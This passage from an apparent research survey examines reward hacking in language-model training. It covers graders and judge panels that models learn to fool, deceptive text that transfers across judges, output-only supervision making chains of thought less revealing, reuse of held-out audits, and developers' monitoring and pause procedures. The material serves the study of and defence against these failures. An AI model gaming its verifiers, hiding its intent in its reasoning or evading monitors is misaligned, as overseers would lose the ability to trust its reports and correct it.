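Even so, some probe penalties work. In *hacktrace* (2026), a probe penalty at full weight left cheating at 30–39% after 120 steps. With further training, cheating fell to zero, compared with 50.9% for a penalty based on the model's reports about itself. At half weight, the probe penalty did worse than the self-report penalty. The paper notes that even at full weight, a detected shortcut could earn more reward than an honest failure. Li and colleagues' reflected penalty is meant to solve this problem.

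A developer with an exact but expensive check can also use it occasionally during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed verifier with the exact one at every tenth step. Where training had previously levelled off, this was mostly enough to restore progress. Where it had collapsed, they needed the exact verifier at every second step. The models usually kept the behaviour that fooled the flawed verifier but learned to combine it with correct answers. Since every response then passed the flawed verifier, almost all further learning came from the exact one.

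All of these conditions come from experiments on small models. Wong and colleagues used one with four billion parameters, and the models that Egashira, Arunkumar, Cundy and their co-authors trained had at most eight billion. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to be easier to read with probes but also quicker to learn what a detector misses. The judges were also much larger than the model they judged. Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters, and GLM 5.1, which held up better, has nearly 190 times as many. A developer training its most capable model has no judge with a comparable advantage.

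## Does a held-out check stay independent of the trained one?

A held-out check is useful only if it catches bad work that the training verifier accepts. If both checks make the same mistakes, a model that learns to fool the training verifier also fools the held-out check, even though the held-out verdicts never entered the reward.

A short calculation shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose each check wrongly accepts a share m of bad work, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. At ρ = 0 the mistakes are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the checks always err together. Of the bad work that gets past the training verifier, the held-out check then also accepts the share

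ε = m + ρ × (1 − m).

With m = 10%, ε is 10% if the checks' mistakes are unrelated and 55% if their correlation is 0.5. Suppose the held-out check rejects 20% of the rewarded rollouts and accepts all correct work. A developer who assumes the mistakes are unrelated would estimate that 0.20 / 0.90, or 22%, of the rewarded rollouts are hacked. If the correlation is 0.5, the true share is 0.20 / 0.45, or 44%.

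### How often judges make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much errors overlap among language models that judge which of two responses is better. On 400 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

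A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of independent judges among these three is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. The most capable models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak judges worked better, because the correlation between the leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones, although its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% against 93.3%). Some of the correlation among the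 best judges may come from wrong reference labels, since a wrong label makes every judge that answers correctly appear to err.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a more reliable reference, the majority label of 100 people per item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Changing the model family helped somewhat more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, but 21 judge configurations were still worth only 2.6 independent votes.

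These studies used fixed sets of responses. Training moves a model toward responses that its verifier wrongly accepts, so the overlap on those responses could be higher or lower than on ordinary ones.

### A grader in the reward and a panel outside it

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tracked a held-out panel throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. A grader model marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

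The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the same responses, but the reward never included its verdicts. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

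To measure hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked at the criteria that the grader credited only at the later one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Field | Grader in the reward | Exploitation rate during training |
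|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, but in medicine the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the point where the model stopped improving. Versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, and their exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

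The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its rise. Real progress over 25 steps is small, so a grader's ordinary mistakes can make up a large part of the new credits it gives, even before the model has learned to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares a training judge with a stronger judge from another model family. For a related reason, it counts only a widening gap between their scores as a sign of hacking, since a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's scores by a constant. But the gap doesn't widen when the model exploits a mistake that both judges make, because both scores rise together.

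Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a wrong credit isn't counted if even one panel judge is lenient. The rates are lower bounds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are right. On about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and failures equally, and the strong grader scored 80. The expert labels therefore don't show that the panel was right when it disagreed with the strong grader, and some of the 15–28% may be ordinary disagreement. The weak grader scored only 75–76, which makes the panel's verdict on the weak runs more credible.

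HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, also supports that conclusion. It uses different questions and criteria, and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. However, each configuration had only one training run.

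The types of grading error also bear on independence. In about 36% of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the grader gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement that had several parts. In 35% it credited something the response had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic instead of the exact claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric grading in general. The evidence is limited because OpenAI built both graders, but it suggests that a better grader may make fewer errors of the same kinds.

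### What the panel couldn't detect

The panel used the same rubrics as the training graders, so it could detect misapplied criteria but not missing ones. To look for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three models to compare responses from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong grader, the models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

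Without the rubric, the judges rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The structure of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A response that lists eight symptoms, two of them wrong, can still meet a criterion that asks for three. During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer responses met more of the criteria that reward inclusion and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics to test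 the cause.

The judges without a rubric were still instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect these instructions, and no human experts decided which response was better. The fall in factual correctness is still hard to dismiss, because more false statements make a medical answer worse.

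HealthBench had a milder form of the same problem. About 76% of its weight rewards inclusion, and the model trained with the strong grader raised its score by almost half. But when the judges compared responses to HealthBench questions without a rubric, their average overall rating of that model's responses fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The benchmark had detected the decline under the weak grader but was a poor guide to faults outside its own criteria.

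In this experiment, changing the criteria revealed more than changing the judges. Three models from three companies all rated the trained model above the original when using the training rubric, but below it without the rubric.

### Tricks that work on other judges

Holding a judge out also gives less protection if the tricks a model learns against one judge work on others. Wong and colleagues tested this in their coding environment by training with a penalty from Qwen3-235B, then scoring the responses with three judges not used in training. In the first three runs, Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 43%, DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 34%, Kimi K2.5's by 33% and GLM 5.1's by 30%. The 95% intervals for the three held-out judges are wide, with the smallest falls at 12–19% and the largest at 48–51%.

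Some of the fall in judge accuracy may come from a larger share of hacks rather than from evasion. Before training, Qwen3-235B was 86% accurate overall but caught only 67% of hacks. If every response became a hack and the judge still caught 67% of them, its accuracy would fall by about a fifth, even if the trained model hadn't learned any new way to evade it. That is about half of the measured fall for Qwen3-235B. All four judges had performed similarly before training, and the intervals for the other three don't rule out a fall of that size.

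Wong and colleagues found signs of evasion in the responses. In runs with the judge's penalty, 29% of hacks came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. Test cases printed with labels rose from 5% to 21%. These additions make a replaced test function look innocent, and they are not specific to Qwen3-235B. But each correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they explain only a small part of them. The researchers caution that the transfer may be due to weak judges or poor prompts, and all the judges used the same prompt.

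Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of transfer in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The small judges set the reward, and GPT-OSS-120B evaluated the result without contributing to the reward directly. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the reward rose while the reference judge's score fell, so the held-out judge detected the problem.

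Training with small judges that reasoned before scoring raised the reference judge's score too. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the model had learned a fixed pattern of deceptive text that got high scores from judges without doing what the user had asked. The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this eight-billion-parameter model's responses above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

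The reasoning judges were trained on the reference judge's reasoning, which Liu and colleagues found essential to the high scores. This made them imitate the reference judge more closely, but probably also passed on its blind spots. A developer who trains a judge to imitate the audit judge therefore gives up some of the audit's independence before reinforcement learning begins. Imitation doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled, although OpenAI developed both that model and the reference judge.

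Putting several judges into the reward doesn't remove the mistakes they share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four models, and the trained model still found strategies that worked on all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, described the same limit for *reward models*, networks trained to predict human preferences. Groups with separate pretraining were harder to hack than groups that differed only in their fine-tuning, but some hacks still worked because every model in the group made similar errors. A hack that works on a varied panel in the reward is also more likely to work on a judge of the same kind held out of the reward.

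### Reasoning that nobody graded

Many developers hope to keep the chain of thought as an independent check by grading only the model's output, as OpenAI proposed after its experiment with a chain-of-thought monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this training can still make the reasoning less revealing, and attributes the effect to two mechanisms.

Generalization is one way a held-out check can lose its independence. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so an update that makes outputs look safe can also make the reasoning look safe, even if no grader reads that reasoning.

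The other mechanism works through the reward. A model writes its output after its reasoning, and harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking output more likely. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group contain a hack, and eight describe it openly in their reasoning. An output-only monitor flags six of the eight rollouts with open reasoning and two of the other eight. If flagged rollouts get a reward of 0 and the rest get 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each advantage is +1 or −1. The average advantage is −0.5 for rollouts with open reasoning and +0.5 for the others. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all of its tokens, including the reasoning, so the model becomes less likely to describe its hacks.

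The paper introduces two mitigations for these problems and reports that they give a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training. Weakening the generalization effect requires partly separating what the model learns about outputs from what it learns about reasoning. Weakening the reward effect requires keeping the penalty for a bad output from changing the probability of the reasoning before it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not by itself do either.

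A reasoning monitor can therefore lose accuracy even if its verdicts never enter the reward. To check for this, a developer needs to confirm hacks with other evidence, such as file changes, and then count how often the reasoning reveals them at successive checkpoints.

### Degrees of independence

An audit can differ from the training verifier in its problems, its judge, its criteria or the kind of evidence it uses. These changes roughly form a scale, from the least independence to the most:

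| What the audit changes | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The problems | Memorized answers and tricks tied to particular tasks | Bad work that the check accepts on every task |
| The judge | Criteria that the training grader applied too loosely | Faults missing from the criteria, and mistakes that judges share |
| The criteria | Faults that the old criteria left out | Convincing claims that the judge can't verify |
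| The kind of evidence | Work that looks right but fails when someone runs or measures it | Faults that the new measurement doesn't cover |

Using new problems, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't expose the faulty date function if the new tests also omit leap days. A new judge with the same checklist might notice that the training grader had given credit for input checks that weren't there, but it would still overlook leap years if the checklist omits them. A criterion that requires the function to follow the calendar exposes the fault if the judge examines the code closely enough. Running the function on 29 February exposes the fault no matter how persuasive the accompanying explanation is.

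The scale is only approximate, because an audit can change several things at once and still share a weakness with the trained check. HealthBench had new questions, new criteria and a new grader, but its criteria still mostly rewarded responses for what they included. A signal can also come from an unusual source without being independent of the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much less likely the model was to produce rubric-guided responses when it couldn't see the rubric. This measure needs no outside judge, and its correlation with the panel's score was 0.91–0.97 in the four main runs. It also identified roughly when training with the weak grader stopped helping. But its standard is a set of responses written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

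*SeekJudge* (2026) compares model judges with fixed rules in the training of agents that operate ordinary computer applications. A model judge set the reward, and rules from the OSWorld benchmark separately scored every training rollout. With a judge called CUAJudge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points over 75 steps according to the judge, but by only 5.1 according to the rules. With the paper's own judge, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points.

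*No Free Checker* proposes reporting such results as the ratio of the gain measured by checks outside the training to the gain measured by the training verifier. A ratio of 1 means the outside checks confirm the whole gain, and 0 means they confirm none of it. With the OSWorld rules as the outside check, the ratio is about 0.17 for CUAJudge and 0.69 for SeekJudge. The survey recommends publishing both gains as well, because the ratio becomes unstable when the gain measured by the training verifier is small.

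The more independent the outside check is, the more informative a high ratio is. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel's judges confirmed the gain when they used the rubric but reported a loss without it. The deceptive model trained by Liu and colleagues would also have had a high ratio if the ratio were calculated with GPT-OSS-120B.

Evidence of a different kind usually takes more resources to collect. *No Free Checker* finds this trade-off across about 150 verifiers for robots, where verdicts that take fewer resources and come more often tend to be less informative about whether the task succeeded. A developer can limit the resources needed by collecting this evidence only for a random sample of the work that both the training verifier and the held-out judge accept, since any bad work they both missed will be there. If engineers run and read 100 such solutions and find nothing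 wrong, about 3% of all the solutions accepted by both could still be bad, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no bad solutions about one time in twenty. With 300 solutions, the limit is about 1%. Both figures assume that the engineers recognize every bad solution they examine.

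## How much a held-out test loses each time its results are used

Those sample sizes assume that the engineers examine a new sample each time. Many audits instead reuse one fixed set of hidden tests. The developer runs them on a checkpoint, changes the training data or the tasks in response, and runs them again on the next checkpoint. The verdicts never set a reward, but after enough rounds the developer may have chosen a model partly because it happens to do well on these tests. Statisticians call it *adaptive data analysis* when earlier results from a dataset determine what the analyst tries next on that dataset.

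### A high score from random guesses

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes/no items, and someone who knows nothing about them can submit answers and see the scores. They choose each answer by coin toss. The expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If the score is below half, they flip every answer, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. With this rule, random guesses score 51.3% on average.

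They repeat this with many sets of guesses and then answer each item by majority vote. With 100 sets, an item gets about 51.3 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. For k sets and n items, the expected score of the vote is approximately

Φ(√(2k / (πn))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ten queries give an apparent accuracy of 53%, 100 give 60% and 1,000 give 79%. On new items the vote is still right only half the time, because it combines nothing but coin tosses.

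Blum and Hardt (2015) introduced this attack in *The Ladder* to study the public rankings of machine learning competitions. Their version discards the low-scoring guesses instead of flipping them. The same calculation then gives 57% after 100 queries and 71% after 1,000. They prove that the error grows in proportion to √(k/n).

Testing many candidates is much less harmful if the developer chooses them all before seeing any scores. If 1,000 candidates chosen this way are tested on 1,000 items, a standard bound gives a 95% probability that every score is within about 7 points of the candidate's true accuracy. The bound also covers the random guesses, but the majority vote is off by 29 points because the attacker built it from their scores.

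Ordinary methods of analysis can inflate a held-out score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in both datasets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out data. A developer could make the same mistake by testing hundreds of small changes to a training recipe, keeping those that seem to lower the hack rate on the audit, and combining them.

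### Counting what the audit has revealed

The damage depends on how much information about the test items reaches the final model. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure this with *mutual information*, written I, which here is the average amount by which knowing the final model reduces uncertainty about the sampled items. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the model's score on n sampled items and its score on new ones is at most

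√(I / (2n)).

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) proves a general version for items drawn independently from one distribution. In the formula, I is in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

A developer doesn't have to calculate I exactly, because it can't exceed the amount of information the audit has released. If the developer has learned only ten yes/no answers from the audit, I is at most ten bits. The table applies the bound to different uses of an audit.

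| What the audit releases | Bits, at most | Largest expected gap, 1,000 items | Largest expected gap, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision to release or reject a model | 1 | 2 points | 0.6 points |
| The best of 20 checkpoints | 4.3 | 4 points | 1 point |
| Ten yes/no answers | 10 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 100 yes/no answers | 100 | 19 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 yes/no answers | 1,000 | 59 points | 19 points |
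| A verdict on each of 40,960 rollouts | 40,960 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The random-guessing attack uses one bit per query, which is whether the score is below half. It gains 10 points after 100 queries and 29 points after 1,000, about half of what the bound allows, so the bound is fairly realistic for someone who deliberately exploits the audit.

The last row corresponds to the 160-step training run by Lu and colleagues, if the audit had scored every rollout with the same bank of items. With 1,000 items, the bound reaches 100 points after about 2,900 bits and rules nothing out. Keeping it at 5 points for 40,960 bits would take about 5.7 million items. Verdicts that are easy to predict carry less information. If 98% of rollouts pass, each verdict carries at most 0.14 bits on average, but the total can still reach about 5,800 bits, more than enough to make the bound useless with 1,000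 items. Counting bits therefore can't rule out that the model has overfitted to the items, though it doesn't prove that it has.

One release decision therefore weakens an audit very little, while using the audit in the reward can exhaust it within a single run. Checkpoint selection falls between the two, and the loss depends on how close the candidates are in quality. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, chance alone decides which one scores highest, and the bound on the bias is 4 points. Russo and Zou show that a clear difference in quality reduces the bias, because the choice then depends less on chance. If one checkpoint would win on 95% of possible samples, and the others shared the remaining 5% equally, the bound would fall to 1.3 points.

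### Ways to make an audit last longer

A developer can make an audit last longer by releasing less information each time. On 1,000 yes/no items, an exact score near 50% can carry about 6 bits, while a pass or fail result carries at most one. Rounding the score helps only if the steps are large compared with the sampling error. When Blum and Hardt wrote, the competition platform Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places. With 4,000 items, the sampling error is nearly one percentage point, so this rounding hid almost nothing. Kaggle relied mainly on limiting how often participants could submit.

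Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. This blocks most of the attack because new bests soon become rare. Among 1,000 random guesses, only seven or eight on average beat all the earlier ones, even without a margin, and the attacker learns little from the rest. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, instead of with the square root of that number. It guarantees an accurate estimate only of the best score so far, not of every model's score.

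The Ladder's protection weakens if several teams query the same items separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items it needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer with several teams should therefore keep one shared record of the best score.

Dwork and colleagues propose two methods that use up a budget only when the audit finds a problem. In *Thresholdout*, the analyst first estimates a score from the training data. The algorithm compares this estimate with the held-out score, adding random noise to the comparison. If the two are close, it returns the training estimate. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with added noise and reduces the budget by one unit. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

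In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data and reported accuracy to within its tolerance of 4 points. In a second simulation, where 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The guarantee doesn't require the first estimate to come from training data, so a developer auditing an agent could estimate the pass rate from a separate set of development tests and use the hidden tests only to check whether that estimate is badly wrong.

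Their second method, *SparseValidate*, answers yes/no questions and limits both the number of questions and the number of alarms. Suppose a developer may ask 100 times whether something has gone wrong, and the audit closes after the third alarm. Only 166,751 possible records of 100 answers contain at most three alarms, so the record carries about 17 bits instead of 100. With 1,000 items, the bound falls from 19 points to 8. The audit can therefore answer many questions if alarms are rare, but it closes early if it keeps finding problems.

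Adding noise to each answer further reduces the information it carries. Russo and Zou calculate that if the sampling error and the added noise both follow normal distributions, an answer carries ½ × ln(1 + β) nats, where β is the variance of the sampling error divided by the variance of the noise. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the sampling error, this is about 0.08 bits. A hundred such answers about 1,000 items then give a bound of 5 points. However, each answer is typically off by almost 5 points, so the developer can detect only large rises in hacking.

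Adding noise to the test results can slow the growth of error over a long series of queries. Without noise, the error after k queries can grow with √k. If the developer gradually increases the noise as queries accumulate, the error grows at most with the fourth root of k. Going from one query to 10,000 could therefore multiply the error by 100 without noise, but by about 10 with it.

Because the information from successive answers adds up, Russo and Zou suggest fixing an *information budget* in advance. A developer who accepts an expected gap of up to 5 points can use about 7 bits from an audit of 1,000 items, or 72 bits from an audit of 10,000. Halving the accepted gap divides the budget by four. The developer also has to count informal uses, such as an engineer looking at the audit results before deciding which loophole to repair. A list of the tasks the model failed reveals far more information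 than the total score.

Using fresh items for each test removes the problem more directly, because earlier choices can't depend on items nobody has used. A developer with 1,000 items could divide them into ten sets of 100 and use each set once. Each result would be unbiased, but its standard error could be as large as 5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the full set. Reuse makes sense when the developer needs more precision than a small fresh set offers and can limit what each result reveals.

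### What happened with real test sets

Researchers have reused public test sets for years without most of these precautions, with less overfitting than the worst case suggests. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues published results on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled images. They had followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3–15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% lower on the new ImageNet set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the old and new images rather than to reuse. Models that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues analysed more than one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of severe overfitting.

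Blum and Hardt found the same in one competition they examined, on predicting the quality of photographs. Its 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, or about nine each, and the public ranking used 3,600 items. Even the attack with flipped guesses would gain less than 2 points from nine submissions on 3,600 yes/no items, so this competition provides little evidence about heavier use. Blum and Hardt also suggest why reuse often does little harm. If researchers react only when a result clearly beats the previous best, they behave much as if the Ladder were in place.

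In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents repeatedly change a training script, train a model and check it against the same validation set. The eight datasets covered tasks such as classifying images and training small language models. In one condition the agents saw full scores, and in another they learned only whether each model was the best so far. Agents given only this one bit of feedback did at least as well as those given full scores. For 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the method's error margin was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh.

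They offer a different explanation for the lack of overfitting: successful training methods have short descriptions. A second agent, which had no access to the validation set or the first agent's code, largely reproduced the results from a 32-token prompt. A prompt that short can't carry many details about individual validation items.

When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the agents did overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. These gains disappeared when a second agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt. Comparing the original and reproduced results separated checkpoints that exploited the validation data from those that did not, with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity. A developer could check a small training run the same way,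 by having another team without access to the audit repeat it from a brief description.

The risk grows when an audit reports several criteria. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows this for language model benchmarks with five to ten categories. In the paper's attack, the attacker takes two models and creates thousands of *routers*, random rules that decide which model answers each prompt. The attacker submits them all, then combines the promising ones by majority vote.

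They compared two rules for releasing scores. The first released a score only when a router set a new record for the overall average. The second released a router's scores in every category unless an earlier submission was at least as good in all categories and better in at least one. Many more routers qualified under the second rule, since a router can be strong in one category and weak in another.

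A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first against the original models on the reused items but not on held-out ones. Averaged over four benchmarks, 95% of trials with category scores produced a false winner, compared with 49% of trials with the overall average. On HELM Lite, one of the four, the rates were 99% and 1%. The final router did not rank first on the held-out items in any trial. Requiring a clear improvement made false winners less common but did not eliminate them. On another benchmark, HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a point still produced false winners in 67% of trials with category scores and 8% with the overall average.

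Audits for reward hacking often report separate rates for edited tests, copied answers and false claims of success. If the developer releases only clear improvements on a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But Allouah and Duchi prove that if developers can weigh the criteria however they like, the number of items needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions once there are about as many criteria as the logarithm of the number of submissions. Their attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. They leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem, so the good record of the older test sets is still relevant. But that record comes mostly from people who tried a limited number of ideas and watched one main score, while automated development can try many more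 ideas and track several scores.

### Errors that fresh items repeat

All of these bounds compare a score on sampled items with the score the same check would give on new items from the same source. They cover errors due to chance, but not a blind spot that the old and new items share, like the missing leap day.

Such a blind spot can lead a developer to choose the worse model even when the developer receives almost no information from the audit. Suppose model A solves 90% of tasks, and the audit accepts exactly those solutions. Model B solves 85%, but another 10% of its solutions are wrong in a way that the audit always accepts, so model B scores 95%. The developer asks which model is better and receives one bit. With 1,000 items, the bound for one bit is 2 points. On fresh items from the same source, model B again scores about 95%, which makes the developer more confident in the worse model.

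## What AI developers keep out of the reward in practice

OpenAI combines the three answers. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for making a *safety case* before reinforcement learning begins. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read it. It also recommends reviewing training tasks to repair faulty ones and tuning graders to penalize detected hacks.

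*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the reason for treating reasoning differently from outputs. If training rewards outputs that show no intent to misbehave, the outputs may stop showing that intent, but reasoning that no grader scores may still show it.

The guidelines describe what OpenAI thinks developers should do, and the company was still implementing them when it published them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the flagship model it released that September, states more cautiously that the company is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure came from grading the reasoning directly. That claim allows for small or accidental exposures, and it doesn't cover indirect pressure, since grading outputs alone can make reasoning less revealing.

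OpenAI also holds out some sources of test material. To make Astra resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, OpenAI trained it on attacks that other models had written. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. This is stricter than holding out some prompts from an attacker used in training, because a defence that works only against that attacker would fail on the new attacker's prompts.

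### When graders see reasoning by accident

Anthropic evidently intends to keep reasoning away from its graders too, since it has reported exceptions as accidents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collected these cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. According to Redwood, Anthropic disclosed in a risk update that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed reasoning in far fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of the run.

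Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the earlier error. In the Alignment Forum version of the article, the author adds that the exposure significantly lowers confidence that Mythos Preview's reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave.

The harm from exposing the reasoning to a grader depends on what the grader does with it. A script that only runs tests returns the same verdict whether or not its input includes the reasoning. A grader model told to penalize cheating may give a lower score when the reasoning openly describes a hack, which gives the model being trained an incentive to stop describing it.

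The 8% exposure is worth taking seriously because open reasoning about a hack usually earns no extra reward, so there may be little to counteract even weak pressure against it. The exposure alone doesn't show that Mythos Preview's reasoning became less candid.

Developers can test for such errors in a trial run by inserting a unique random string into the reasoning and searching every grader's input for it. A match would reveal the error before it affected a long training run.

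### What happens when a monitor flags a training run

OpenAI's monitors have access to the reasoning that its graders aren't supposed to see. By late October 2026, the monitors covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. They also covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

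NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the stages of OpenAI's monitoring. Most activity first passes through probes. The most advanced training runs skip this stage, and a reviewer model examines the agent's reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. Some investigating agents look for security incidents, such as an escape from the test environment, and others look for misalignment.

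The most serious flags alert people and can stop the run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains that such an alert pages the company's safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. By November, OpenAI had a control that stops a workload's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

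None of these steps changes a rollout's reward. In its August post, OpenAI describes better reward models, which detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, as a separate measure from monitoring. It doesn't say whether a monitor's flag can also lower the reward.

A monitor can influence training through the staff who read its findings, even if its flags never enter the reward. If staff find a hack in a model's reasoning and tune a grader to penalize that hack, training favours hacks that the reasoning doesn't reveal. The same happens when developers use the reasoning to choose which tasks to repair.

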